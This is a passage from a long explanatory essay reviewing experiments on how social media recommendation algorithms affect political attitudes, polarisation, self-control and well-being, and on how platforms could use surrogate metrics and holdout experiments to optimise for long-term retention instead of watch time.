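The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" with a stronger treatment. Instead of letting people choose videos, the researchers showed them a sequence about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Opinions again did not shift substantially. Liu's team stresses that it cannot rule out effects from long exposure or effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

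### More news on the real YouTube

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, changed people's recommendations on YouTube itself. Participants installed a browser extension that played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. The videos came from a balanced mix of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. YouTube counted these videos in each participant's viewing history and began recommending more news.

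The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos during the study. They randomly assigned them to hidden videos played by an extension, a banner explaining why news is worth watching, or no change. In the hidden-video group, news rose from 4.5 to 18.7 per cent of what people watched over two weeks, compared with 3.6 per cent in the unchanged group. A week after the extension stopped playing the videos, the share was still 8.7 per cent. The banner had no detectable effect, although most participants already agreed that following the news was important.

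This is strong evidence that recommendations influence what people watch, and that their influence can outlast the change that produced it. But people still used their own judgement. Although recommendations to very conservative participants became less one-sided, these participants kept choosing videos further to the right than the ones YouTube offered.

Watching more news was not associated with any change in affective polarisation, political participation, support for democratic norms or the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that two weeks may have been too short. Participants watched about one extra news video per active day, and since the mix was balanced, there was little reason to expect opinions to move in one direction. The analysis of attitudes was also less rigorous than the analysis of viewing. It related survey answers to how much news each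 person watched, which depended partly on their own choices, instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The clearest effect on affective polarisation came from an experiment that targeted hostile posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Like Gauthier and colleagues, they did not need the platform's permission, because a browser extension changed the feed before the user saw it.

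Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes how the system worked. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards political opponents, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The system flagged any post that expressed at least four of them. Before the experiment changed participants' feeds, about a tenth of the posts in them met this threshold.

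The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, and 1,256 people completed them. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91 per cent. In the other, it inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feed was unchanged. Participants used their feeds as normal for three days before the changes began, and the changes ran for seven days. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they chose not to remove posts because of concerns about censorship.

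On the day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more flagged posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group did (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, though this doesn't mean that a week of seeing fewer flagged posts would reverse three years of that rise.

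The two effects were oddly similar. If every flagged post had the same influence, cutting exposure by 91 per cent should have had about four times the effect of raising it by 23 per cent. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a fourfold difference, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how it grows with exposure.

Short surveys placed in the feed also showed immediate changes in mood. Anger fell by 5 points and sadness by 4 on a 100-point scale when participants saw fewer flagged posts, and both rose by similar amounts when they saw more. These differences did not appear in the final survey, so they probably faded quickly. Nobody surveyed participants after that to see whether the change in their feelings about the other party faded too.

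In the study, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect could be smaller for an average user, because participants had agreed to use X on a computer and the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics. It could also be smaller outside an election campaign.

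The changes did not significantly affect how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reshared posts. The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, argued that the study links problematic content to higher engagement, and that this gives platforms an incentive not to reduce polarisation. The preprint only partly supports this, because political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but flagged posts got no more than other political posts.

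The study found no difference in engagement between the feeds. If two feeds keep people on X for the same length of time, a system that maximises time will not favour the one that makes them less hostile. Platforms might also be able to demote hostile posts without losing much watch time. But a sample of 1,256 people is too small to measure any loss accurately, since large platforms care about changes of a fraction of a per cent.

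### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Exposure | Political opinions | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | 7 weeks | Moved to the right | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
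| Liu's team | Slanted lists on a copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | Little change | No clear change |
| Yu and colleagues | More balanced news on YouTube | 2 weeks | Not reported | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | 1 week | Not reported | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |

One week of an experiment on X changed people's feelings about the other party and three months of one on Facebook did not, so what the researchers altered seems to matter more than how long the experiment lasted. Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one alters many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts, which might have made them less hostile, but also more political and untrustworthy content, which might have had the opposite effect. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts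 they expected to cause hostility. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, reconciles the studies in a similar way.

The attitudes that changed also match the content people saw. Posts that attack the other party changed how people felt about that party. A feed with more conservative activists changed opinions on subjects those activists were probably discussing, such as the investigations into Trump. That feed may not have contained many more hostile posts, which could be why affective polarisation stayed the same.

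Some of the difference probably comes from how people use each platform. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X's algorithmic feed were political. Before Yu and colleagues changed anything, news and other political videos made up only about a sixth of what their YouTube participants watched. The two teams defined politics differently, but a recommender has less opportunity to influence political opinions when it mostly recommends music or sport.

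Another possible explanation is that platforms influence the research they take part in. Meta helped to run the 2020 study and, according to Science Media Centre Spain, funded it. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work on the copied YouTube site, lists an unrestricted grant from Meta among its funding. Gayo Avello stressed that the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which had no platform involvement, appeared to contradict a study the platform had approved.

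Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X and also found no effect from switching an algorithm off. Their result makes it less likely that Meta's involvement produced the null result in 2020. A platform could still influence findings in other ways, since it decides which experiments to allow and how its algorithm behaves while they are running.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments lasted longer than three months, whereas someone who joined YouTube as a teenager may have used it for fifteen years. Liu, Baum and colleagues note practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. A shift too small to measure in one month might become important if it were repeated for years.

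The effects of a feed algorithm may not keep growing. On X, people who switched the algorithm on resembled its long-standing users after only seven weeks, which suggests that most of the change may happen early. A study that surveyed people at seven weeks, six months and two years could show whether the effects level off or continue to grow.

Like A/B tests, the experiments also miss spillovers, such as changes in what politicians, journalists and creators produce for everyone.

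None of these studies isolated the effect of optimising for watch time, which is their most important limitation for the argument here. Guess and colleagues compared whole feeds that combine many signals, as did Gauthier and colleagues. Piccardi and colleagues left X's ranking in place and reordered its output, and Liu and colleagues set the slant of their lists by hand. Yu and colleagues changed the viewing history that YouTube's algorithm learned from but not what it was designed to maximise.

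To isolate the effect of watch time, a platform would have to randomly assign users to versions of a recommender that differ only in the weight on predicted watch time, and survey their political attitudes for a year or more. Without such an experiment, the case that watch-time ranking changes political attitudes has to combine two separate findings, that ranking changes what people watch and that some changes in what people see affect what they think.

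## What does heavy use do to well-being and self-control?

Many people say they spend more time on their phones than they want to, and a system that maximises watch time counts the unwanted minutes as a success. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, asked 1,933 American adults about their smartphone use in spring 2020. About 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount, and 0.5 per cent said too little. The rest said too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by about a third. Facebook was the app people most wanted to use less.

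People may say this because it sounds like the respectable answer. Only 19 per cent of the same people thought their phones made their lives worse. The three economists therefore ran an experiment to see what people would do if they had help using their phones less.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means a person uses the app more than they would have chosen in advance. This is an economic definition, not a medical one. The manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis does not list social media addiction as a disorder, as the researchers point out in *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy brief on the experiment.

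### A bonus for using less

The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used each one on their phones. The researchers then offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

If the apps were not habit-forming, people should return to their usual use as soon as the payments stop. While the payments lasted, the bonus group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39 per cent. The gap was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while had apparently weakened the habit.

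The researchers told people about the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who planned around their habit would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. The bonus group cut their use by only about five minutes a day in those three weeks, roughly 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for a person who plans fully. They did this little even though they understood the habit well enough to predict correctly that their use would stay lower after the payments ended.

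Habit formation isn't necessarily bad. A person who practises the piano enjoys it more later, and someone who follows a series of lectures on YouTube may get more out of each one. Habit formation does damage when people already use an app more than they want to.

### Limits that people set for themselves

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60 per cent of participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. People who expect to give in to temptation may want such a limit, but it has no benefit for anyone who always uses an app exactly as much as they want.

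Limits were optional, but 89 per cent of the group set one strict enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the experiment. On average, having the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, and participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. The control group underestimated their future use of the apps by about six minutes a day, even though each survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

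The novelty of the tool doesn't seem to explain the result, since the limits still reduced use by 19 minutes a day in the final week, six weeks after the last survey. But the surveys had guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. About half the time saved went to other apps on the same phone.

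### How much use comes from self-control problems?

The 22 minutes probably understate the problem, because giving in to temptation today also strengthens the habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song model this with a habit stock, s, which depends on past use, x:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ).

Here t is a three-week period, and ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much of the habit carries over. If ρ is 0.5 and someone with no habit uses an app for 40 hours in one period and then stops, the stock is 20 in the next period, 10 in the one after that, and keeps halving. A larger stock makes further use more appealing. In the moment, temptation raises the perceived value of each hour by γ, which the person would not have counted when planning ahead.

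A simplified version, in which people ignore their habits when deciding how much to use an app, shows how the two forces combine. Suppose temptation adds 22 minutes a day, and each lasting extra minute strengthens the habit enough to add another 0.54 minutes. The total is then

22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 22/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 48 minutes.

The 0.54 is chosen here to match the economists' main estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of participants' use. Their full model also allows for people who partly plan around their habits.

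Individuals vary widely around this average. Self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions, such as a straight-line relation between the cost of using an app and how much people use it. The participants were volunteers, on average younger and better educated than American adults overall, and the estimate rose when the researchers adjusted for such differences.

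People can use an app more than they think they should without being worse off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across all American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

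The effects on well-being were also modest. The bonus raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither the bonus nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, though participants had been using the apps less for at most six weeks when they answered the last survey.

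### Paying people to leave

Deactivation experiments test the bigger change of giving up a platform altogether. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Subjective well-being rose, and people reported spending more time both with family and friends and watching television alone.

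A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that tested chronological feeds. Researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of these users $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off it for the first week only, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

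| Experiment | Participants | Emotional state or well-being | Political knowledge | Political polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,897 | Improved by 0.09 standard deviations | News knowledge fell | Fell |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Improved by 0.060 | News knowledge fell by 0.098; overall knowledge did not change significantly | No significant change |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Improved by 0.041, not significant after adjustment for the number of tests | Overall knowledge did not change significantly | No significant change |

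*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the emotional results for 2020. Participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook raised happiness by 0.064 standard deviations and reduced depression by 0.039. Anxiety fell by 0.028, though this could have been due to chance. Leaving Instagram raised happiness by 0.044, while the improvements in depression and anxiety were smaller and could also have been due to chance.

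Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. The researchers compare this improvement with that from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22 per cent of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent.

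Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those unwilling to leave the platform for the money offered did not take part. The heaviest users may therefore respond differently from the participants. Some participants also returned early, and 15 to 20 per cent of the deactivation group used the platform on any given day, so the researchers scaled up the measured differences to estimate the effect of not using it at all.

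Software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time this freed up on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. If those apps harm well-being in the same way as Instagram, the experiment could not detect the harm they have in common.

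Here too, use stayed lower after the payments ended. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that in the weeks after the 2020 experiment, people who had left Facebook spent 23 per cent less time on it than the control group, and people who had left Instagram spent 15 per cent less. A weaker habit would explain this, but so would a change of opinion, since people who left either platform also came to trust its political information slightly less.

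### What people lost by leaving

Leaving Facebook made people worse informed about current events. In 2020 they became 0.098 standard deviations worse at telling real news events from plausible invented ones. They may also have become slightly better at recognising false claims circulating online, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but this result was not significant after adjustment for the number of tests. People who leave may see both less news and less misinformation.

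The two experiments gave different results on polarisation. In 2018, leaving Facebook brought people's opinions on policy issues closer together by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation also fell by 0.06, but this could have been chance. In 2020, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 for each platform, which was not significant after adjustment. The 2020 results also rule out an effect on policy opinions larger than 0.04 in either direction. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge*, Gentzkow suggests that people hear so much about politics before a presidential election that social media adds little. The two surveys also asked about different issues.

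### When everyone joins or leaves at once

When one person leaves Facebook, their friends are still there, so the experiments so far can't show what happens when a whole community gains or loses a platform. For a social network, that effect may matter more than the effect of one person leaving.

Some evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when the site opened to American colleges in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the 2004 and 2005 roll-out to study Facebook's effect on students. If mental health gets worse at colleges that have just gained access, but not at similar colleges still waiting, Facebook is a likely cause. The researchers concluded that its arrival had worsened students' mental health.

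Since whole campuses joined at about the same time, the study could capture effects on students who never opened an account, such as missing out on events that others organised online. But Facebook had no news feed then, as Allcott and colleagues note, so engagement-based ranking of a feed can't have caused the harm. The study is evidence that a social network can make students unhappy, perhaps by encouraging them to compare themselves with others, but it doesn't show whether a modern ranked feed adds to this or reduces it.

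The network effects described earlier can also keep people on a platform that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) call this a collective trap. Consider a student who would rather have no app at all, and values that outcome at zero. Using the app along with her friends is worth −$10 to her, and staying off it while they use it is worth −$60. She would need $50 to leave alone, but would pay $10 to make the app disappear for everyone. (These figures are invented.)

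Suppose a user would want $50 to quit an app while everyone else stayed on it, mostly to make up for being left out. That sum would overstate the app's benefit to her, because she wouldn't be left out if the app didn't exist. According to Allcott and colleagues, Bursztyn and colleagues found that social media had positive value for users when they considered only their own access, but negative value once the harm to people who don't use it was counted. Estimates of a platform's value based on what each person would accept to quit on their own could therefore be much too high.

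People can be caught in a collective trap without losing self-control. The student in the example might use the app for as long as she planned, so a tool that limits her screen time would not help her. She needs her friends to leave too. Some American parents have tried to solve the same problem with a pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, which takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade have signed.

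### The dispute over adolescents

The strongest public concern is about teenagers, but the bonus, limit and deactivation experiments all studied adults. Psychologists such as Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that social media has contributed to a sharp decline in young people's mental health. They point out that the decline came as smartphones and social media spread, and that heavier users report worse mental health in surveys. The scale of the decline makes the argument hard to dismiss. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, psychological distress rose by 0.37 standard deviations on a standard measure between 2008 and 2022.

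Sceptics, among them the psychologist Candice Odgers, reply that the associations between social media use and poor mental health are mostly small or mixed. Where an association exists, it may arise because teenagers who are already unhappy turn to their phones. Many other things changed for young people over the same years, so timing alone can't show that social media is the cause.

More surveys of the same kind are unlikely to settle this. By 2022, one review of the evidence had already included 226 of these correlational studies. Allcott and colleagues tested such methods on their own participants and compared the results with those from the experiment. The correlational estimates were wrong, and not consistently in one direction. This weakens both sides' use of correlations, because the size of an association doesn't show the size of the effect.

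The 2020 deactivation experiment also provides some of the best recent evidence on young adults. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for younger men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large. This fits concerns about Instagram and young women. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison before the experiment, and the differences between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more from leaving than younger people did, so young people were not consistently the more vulnerable group.

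Among all people aged 18 to 24, the estimated gain from leaving Instagram was about 17 per cent as large as the decline in mental health since 2008. This estimate measures the effect of one person leaving for five weeks, not of a whole generation growing up with the app, so it doesn't show what share of the decline Instagram caused. That share could be larger than 17 per cent if young people are also harmed by their friends' use, or smaller if the benefits of leaving wear off.

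Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may form habits more easily than adults and be worse at noticing their own lack of self-control. They say adolescents may also gain more from social media, especially if it connects them with people like themselves whom they could not meet locally. They consider it unclear whether no use is better for young people than unrestricted use.

Their 2026 brief also cites a growing number of studies in which restricting phones in schools improved pupils' well-being, academic results or both. These studies come closer to the population at issue, but they are an even less precise test of social media, because a ban removes messages, games and the temptation to look things up during a lesson, along with every feed. Classmates also lose their phones together, which may ease the fear of missing out that keeps individual users on an app.

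Evidence on short video is weaker still. The bonus and limit experiment took place in 2020, before much of the growth in short-video feeds, and TikTok was not among its six apps. In the deactivation experiment, TikTok was one of the apps people switched to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song think curated short-video feeds may be among the most engaging parts of social media, which would make the 31 per cent estimate out of date. But people may watch a feed for longer because they enjoy it more, because they find it harder to stop, or both, and the older experiments can't show which.

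### Does the ranking cause the extra use?

These studies changed how long people spent on a platform or whether they had access to it, but not what the recommender was built to maximise. Their results are relevant to watch-time optimisation only if it leads people to spend more time on the platform and that extra time resembles the time people gave up in the experiments.

Experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, and by Gauthier and colleagues on X, provide good evidence that a platform's own algorithm can get people to use the platform more than a chronological feed does. But those experiments compared whole ranking systems. Only Kuaishou's one-day test of D2Q isolates a change aimed at watch time. It measured a small improvement, which would be 27 seconds for someone who watches an hour a day, over a system that was already maximising watch time.

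It is much less certain that the additional time does harm. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features people would choose in advance from features they use in the moment but would rather not have. Both can raise watch time, but only the second kind makes self-control problems worse. This resembles the distinction between the reflective and impulsive selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and it matters to the lawsuits over addictive design (discussed in a later section). Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell the two kinds of feature apart. Their estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use can't be used to distinguish them, because it covers web browsers as well as ranked feeds and does not separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, messages from friends or boredom.

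Any effect on average well-being would also be hard to measure. In the bonus experiment, 56 fewer minutes a day raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional, which is only a rough guess, a ranking change that added ten minutes a day would lower well-being by about 0.016 standard deviations. A platform would have to survey about 60,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that with a simple comparison. Large platforms could run a survey of that size, but few academics could.

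Measuring how much users want to limit their own use might give a clearer answer. A platform could randomly assign users to rankings that put more or less weight on watch time, and offer both groups the same tool for limiting their use. If the group with more weight on watch time spent longer on the app and also set stricter limits, the ranking would be adding minutes that people did not want. If they spent longer but did not set stricter limits, the extra time would look more like enjoyment.

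## Can a platform optimise for months instead of sessions?

One remedy for a short-term reward is to train the recommender on retention, whether users keep coming back over days, weeks or months. A feed that people gradually tire of, like feed B in the earlier example, would then score badly once they began to stay away. Companies already want retention. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes and usually monitor them every quarter or year. But it is hard to turn such an outcome into something a recommender can learn from.

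### Why retention is hard to train on

Data on whether someone clicked reaches a recommender within seconds, but lasting changes in how often a person visits are rare, take much longer to appear and are only partly due to any one recommendation.

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) measured how often infrequent visitors to a recommendation platform with billions of users became frequent ones, and how long it took. The researchers worked at Google but did not name the platform. Of 2 million people who began as infrequent visitors, only 2.3 per cent had become frequent visitors five months later. When the researchers followed users for ten months, the median time to become a frequent visitor was 14 weeks.

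Suppose someone who made the change saw 50 recommendations a day during those 14 weeks. The system then has to work out from a single result which of about 4,900 recommendations helped, and the real cause may have been a new phone or a school holiday. Reinforcement learning can spread credit over a long sequence of choices, but it needs a lot of data. By the time the platform has collected it, people's interests and the available videos have changed.

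Platforms therefore look for behaviour that appears early and predicts who will come back. They also run a few long experiments, which can show whether the predictions were right.

### Predicting a later outcome from early behaviour

A surrogate metric is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size this way when they cannot wait to see how long patients survive. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction. To predict how a new feed would affect visits in six months' time, a platform could use the method as follows.

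1. Take past users whose behaviour the platform recorded both in their first month and in their sixth. Fit a model that predicts active days in month six from the first month's behaviour and from anything known about the users beforehand.
2. Run a one-month A/B test of the new feed and record the same early behaviour.
3. Use the model to predict each participant's active days in month six. This prediction is the surrogate index.
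4. Subtract the control group's average index from that of the group with the new feed.

In symbols, if S is the early behaviour, X is what the platform knew beforehand and Y is the later outcome, the index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Suppose that, among past users, each extra active day in month one is associated with 0.6 more active days in month six, and each saved video with 0.1 more. If the new feed adds half an active day and one saved video in month one, the estimated gain in month six is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 active days.

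Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The economists then estimated this effect using only the first six quarters of Riverside data and the relationship between early and later employment in three other Californian locations. Their index gave 6.1 points. If they had assumed that the effect in the first six quarters would last, they would have overestimated it at 11.7 points, because the early gains faded. But with only one quarter of data the index gave 1.1 points, so the early period has to be long enough.

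In an example closer to online platforms, which *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) mentions, researchers used surrogates to choose promotional discounts at the Boston Globe. Their study, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), reports that after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on the newspaper's actual revenue over 18 months.

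Many companies use a simpler surrogate, the short-term version of the outcome they care about, such as active days this week in place of active days in six months. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe found this hard to improve on, and they distrusted complicated indices that nobody could explain to the managers who had to act on them. At Netflix, two-week and two-month decisions agreed so closely that a more elaborate index could do little better. Such agreement is a reasonable standard for deciding which version to launch, but a surrogate can get most launch decisions right and still fail on the unusual feed that worries critics.

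### When a feed raises watch time and regret together

The surrogate index depends on three assumptions. The platform must assign the new feed at random, which an A/B test does. Early behaviour must predict the later outcome the same way for past users as for people in the test, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The most demanding assumption, surrogacy, is that the feed affects the later outcome only through what the platform measured early. Once the platform knows someone's early behaviour and background, knowing which feed they had must add nothing to the prediction.

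The following invented case breaks this assumption. A platform measures only watch time in the first month. Unknown to its engineers, the number of days a person uses the app in month six is

10 + 0.2 × (minutes a day in month one) − 2 × (regret in month one),

with regret on a scale from 0 to 10. Among past users regret was always about 2, however long they watched, so the model learned to predict 6 + 0.2 × minutes. The new feed holds people for longer, and they regret more of it.

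| | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day, month one | 30 | 40 |
| Regret, month one | 2 | 4 |
| Predicted active days, month six | 12 | 14 |
| Actual active days, month six | 12 | 10 |

The index predicts a gain of two days, but the feed causes a loss of two. More participants would only make the platform surer of the wrong answer. If it had asked past users about regret and included their answers in the model, the index would have predicted the loss. (Comparability fails here too, because past users who watched for 40 minutes did not have this much regret.)

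Athey and colleagues give a similar example about advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative advertisements, but a company that then judges a clickbait advertisement by its clicks will overestimate its sales. Adding a second surrogate, the time people spend on the seller's website, should reduce the error. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2012 followed the same reasoning.

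A platform cannot use data from a short test and from past users to check whether surrogacy holds, because no one in those data has both a known feed and a known later outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy may fail, and the later outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. A platform can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the feed affects the outcome through routes it did not measure. If that limit is one active day, and comparability holds, the true effect lies within one day of the estimate. That range is too wide to be much help in ranking, where a gain of even a tenth of a day would be very large.

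The assumption is also harder to meet for recommenders because a new feed, unlike a job-training course, keeps affecting people after the early measurements stop, so those measurements can't capture all its effects. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a version of the method for changes that persist, and reports that it outperformed existing ones on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social network, each with more than a million users.

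Hidden traits can also distort estimates of long-term effects. People with a lot of free time watch more in both month one and month six, so in past data, early watching may appear to cause later visits that free time caused. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) analyses this weakness and develops an alternative for such cases. The problem also arises in practice. In a 21-month experiment, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Researchers then used a range of statistical methods to try to reproduce the experiment's results from ordinary user records. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

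Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. In one workshop participant's example, a team finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. The team then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

### Experiments that last for months

The only way to check a surrogate is to wait for the real outcome in at least some experiments. Google's studies of search advertising are an early and unusually clear example. Google wanted to know whether showing people more or worse advertisements taught them to ignore advertisements altogether, an effect it called "ads blindness".

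Running an A/B test for longer would not have isolated what users had learned. A group shown more advertisements clicks differently straight away, because there is more to click on, and this immediate effect can shift with the season or with other changes to the system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated the two effects by showing two groups different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ones. Any difference that remained had to come from the earlier months.

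Suppose a page with more advertisements gets 8 per cent more clicks than the ordinary page from people who are new to it. One group sees the crowded page for three months while another sees the ordinary one. When both groups are then shown the ordinary page, the first group clicks 10 per cent less often than the second. The long-term effect of the crowded page is then about 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.97, a loss of 3 per cent, although a short test would have shown a gain.

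This design produces no result until the three months are over. To track the change as it happened, the team also picked a new random set of users each day and showed them the new advertisements for that day only. They compared these users with people who had been seeing those advertisements for weeks. Both groups were seeing the same advertisements, so the comparison again isolated the effect of past exposure.

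In ten such experiments, people's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the change depended on the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages they led to. Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to take account of this. It also roughly halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business.

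This is the best published case of a large company changing a decision in its users' favour because it considered longer-term effects. Google was still measuring clicks on advertisements, though, and users' irritation counted because it eventually reduced those clicks.

A platform could use the same design to study a feed. It could give two groups different rankings for three months, move both to the same ranking, and see whether one group still opened the app more often. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used this logic when they paid people to use their phones less and tracked their use after the payments stopped.

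### Holdout groups and what they cost

More often, companies keep a holdout group, a small random set of users who get a change, or a series of changes, months after everyone else. At Facebook, an experiment on notifications ran for more than a year. Users who received only the notifications the company judged relevant spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. On YouTube, a more varied homepage raised the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect was still growing after four months.

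A holdout can therefore correct both the sign and the size of an early result. Participants in the workshop said changes to a social media feed take about a month to reach half their long-term effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a two-week test would show about 30 per cent of it and a three-month test nearly 90 per cent.

Long experiments are still rare. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that sometimes test a single feature for three months or longer.

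Lost use is probably not the main obstacle. If a company keeps 1 per cent of its users on an old feed, and the new one would have raised their use by 2 per cent, it loses 0.02 per cent of total use. Engineering is a bigger burden, because someone has to keep the old version running while the rest of the product changes. Managers also have to wait, while competitors and their own engineers produce newer systems.

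Because of these costs, companies tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, and reserve long holdouts for the most important changes. The experiments that last are therefore unrepresentative, and include few of the clearly harmful changes that are most important for a surrogate to recognise. Many holdouts also compare the old product with one that engineers update every few weeks, so they measure the combined effect of a year's changes and can't show which one caused any harm.

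### Rewards built from early behaviour

A company can use experiments to choose which feed to launch, but the recommender still needs a reward for each item. Wang and colleagues at Google looked for behaviour in the first four weeks that predicted which infrequent visitors would become frequent ones within five months. Their model ranked a user who became a frequent visitor above one who did not about 69 per cent of the time. The most reliable predictors were how varied a person's viewing was and how soon they returned to the homepage.

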